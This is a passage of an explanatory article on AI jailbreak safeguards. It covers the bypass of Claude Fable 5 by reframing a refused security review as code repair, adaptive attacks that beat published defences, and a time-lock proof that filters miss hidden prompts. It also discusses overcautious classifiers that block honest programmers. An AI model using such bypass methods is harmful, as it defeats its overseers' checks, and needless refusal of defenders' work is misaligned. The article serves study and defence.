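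Expert time is also a rough measure, as Davies acknowledges. The same people get better with practice, so a later model that takes them 7 hours to break may have improved more than the difference in times shows. Or the first model's time may have been short only because a published attack happened to work on it. Experts also often build on attacks they already know, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop something like the 7-hour attack.

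AISI argues that delaying a determined criminal can be valuable, even if the delay is only hours. The cost of building a model with a given dangerous ability falls over time, so other developers will eventually release similar models with weaker safeguards. Protecting the first models with that ability gives governments and defenders time to prepare, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer".

### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

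In June 2026, a simple bypass showed how hard it can be to decide what a safeguard should block. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to selected partners working on defensive cybersecurity. According to CyberScoop, a security news site, Anthropic said that red teams had spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

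Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite safeguards meant to prevent it. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models, barring foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off access for everyone. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, notes that the government had never used such powers to restrict an AI model, and describes the severity of the vulnerability as contested.

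Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, and Willison (2026) quotes her account. The researchers had given the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. When the researchers asked it to repair the code instead, it did, and they took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the repairs.

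Moussouris argued that these were ordinary defensive requests and that the model had behaved as it should. Programmers need to find a flaw, fix it and check that the fix works. In her view, removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing software. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the technique easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

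Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) compares the results with what weaker models could do. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that the bypass was minor, but the comparison is the right one to make, because blocking help on Fable 5 prevents little harm if an attacker can get the same help from a freely available model.

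The comparison doesn't show that the safeguards worked as intended. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic says the Amazon technique got past the block on some of these requests but didn't unlock the dangerous abilities that the margin protects. An outsider who sees the model do something its safeguards normally block may have no way to tell how much protection is left.

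Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and variations on it may get through more often. Blocked requests now go to Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer, but from a weaker model. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. Moussouris objected in a later post to "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders.

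FAR.AI did not find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because a universal jailbreak and a single ambiguous request are different problems.

### Why a better filter can't remove the ambiguity

Even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than malicious ones when attacks are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests to repair insecure code, 1,000 of them from attackers. A classifier catches 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It blocks 990 requests from attackers and 9,990 from honest programmers, so about ten out of eleven blocked requests are harmless.

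More training can improve those rates only if attackers' requests differ from honest users' requests. As with the question about dangerous medicines, an attacker and an honest user may send exactly the same text, and here the attacker doesn't have to lie.

Checks outside the conversation, like the hospital's login, can help. Anthropic does something similar by limiting Mythos 5 to organisations it has chosen. Judging customers may be more reliable than judging their prompts, but it leaves out small companies and independent researchers whom nobody has vetted.

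### How serious is a jailbreak?

The dispute was harder to resolve because the government and the company had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic has since begun work on a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. According to SecurityBrief UK, a technology news site, the draft uses four criteria and has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
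|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | existing tools give the same help | the jailbreak speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | works for a narrow task | works for many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | needs skilled prompting and many tries | works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | needs specialist knowledge | already well known and available online |

The Amazon bypass would score differently on each. The bypass offered almost no capability gain, if Anthropic's comparison is right, and it seems to have been narrow. But it was easy to find, since many programmers would make the same request without thinking of it as an attack. Turning the answers into working scripts took further manual effort.

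Discoverability and ease matter because a jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours poses a different kind of risk from one that any user can type by accident. A test that reports only whether a jailbreak exists doesn't capture this difference. However, a technique that takes a specialist days to develop scores low on discoverability only until someone posts it on a forum, and then anyone can copy it. A low score may therefore give a company time to fix a jailbreak, but it isn't a good reason to leave the jailbreak unfixed.

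Capability gain, by contrast, can shrink as other models improve, because the same answer then gives an attacker less that they couldn't get elsewhere.

A shared scale would also help when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Anthropic's new programme for Fable 5 is unpaid and covers only cybersecurity, but anyone can submit a jailbreak and also report it to other affected companies.

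### Attackers who know the defence

Many published defences have done well only because nobody attacked them seriously. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks specifically for each of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had mostly tested these defences with fixed lists of old attacks or generic programs, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

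The researchers used automated searches that propose a prompt, score the result and use the score to improve the next attempt. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people. The table gives some results from the automated attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | adds optimised protective text to the prompt | 98% |
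| Circuit Breakers | trains the model against known kinds of attack | 100% |
| PromptGuard | screens text with a small classifier | over 90% |
| PIGuard | screens text with a small classifier | 71% |
| MELON | runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers were designed to stop jailbreaks, and the other four defences to stop prompt injection. Against MELON, an automated search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with knowledge of its design. On a smaller set of scenarios, human attackers together succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

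Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that stops past attacks offers little security, because real attackers will change their methods. A few typos were enough to make many of the old DAN prompts work again.

The results apply less directly to Anthropic's system. The study tested four filters that detect prompt injection, three of them small classifiers that anyone can inspect. The automated attacks received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, whereas a user of a hosted chatbot normally learns only that the system blocked a request. Anthropic had also tested its classifiers against people who knew the design and adapted to it over weeks, which is close to what Nasr and colleagues recommend.

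Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken. AISI measured how much effort that takes. A filter that a well-resourced attacker can break can still stop most people who try, and Nasr and colleagues describe detectors as a useful but limited part of a wider defence.

### What cryptography proves about filters

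Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no efficient filter can recognise every harmful prompt. The proof relies on filters usually having less computing power than the models they protect.

It uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to create but slow to solve. The solver receives a number n, a starting number r and a count t, and has to compute:

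r^(2^t) mod n

This means squaring r repeatedly, t times, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. As far as cryptographers know, nobody can skip the intermediate steps without knowing the two primes whose product is n. The puzzle's maker chose those primes and can take a shortcut.

As a toy example, let n be 33 (3 × 11), r be 2 and t be 6. The solver starts with 2 and squares six times modulo 33, getting 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. The creator knows the primes, so they can subtract one from each and multiply the results, 2 × 10, to get 20. Since 2⁶ is 64, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, the creator only has to compute 2⁴, which is also 16. With much larger numbers, the shortcut still takes a moment, while the full calculation can take as long as the creator likes.

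In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request so that only the answer to a puzzle unlocks it. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. The attacker has a simple text generator write an ordinary-looking prompt, using those digits in place of the random choices it would normally make. A model that has the procedure can recover the digits, solve the puzzle and read the request. A much faster filter can't solve the puzzle in the time it has, and without the answer it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

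No current chatbot is known to work like this, and the model in the proof is built to carry out the procedure. The theorem proves that such models exist, not that every model has this weakness. Ball, Gluch and colleagues accept that their model is contrived but argue that security researchers have dismissed artificial-looking flaws before. In 2016, thieves used one such flaw to take more than $60 million from a program on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network.

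A stronger filter would reduce the imbalance, but it would cost more. Ball, Gluch and colleagues ask how anyone would make sure that a filter as powerful as the model was itself safe.

Checking the answer avoids part of the difficulty, because the attacker usually needs instructions that a person can read. The researchers' second theorem, on output filters, holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, but it concerns answers whose harm is hard to detect, such as a complicated business plan that quietly recommends excluding certain customers. A plain recipe for a poison is easier to recognise, and they acknowledge that filtering is easy in such cases. Attackers who get the model to answer in code are trying to make harmful answers harder to recognise.

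Both theorems concern filters outside the model, and Ball, Gluch and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from such filters alone. The probe in Anthropic's newer system is a partial exception, because it reads the model's internal numbers as the model works. If a model decoded a hidden request, the decoded meaning could show up in those numbers even though the outside filter had no access to it. The proof doesn't cover that case, so researchers would need experiments to find out whether a probe would detect the meaning.
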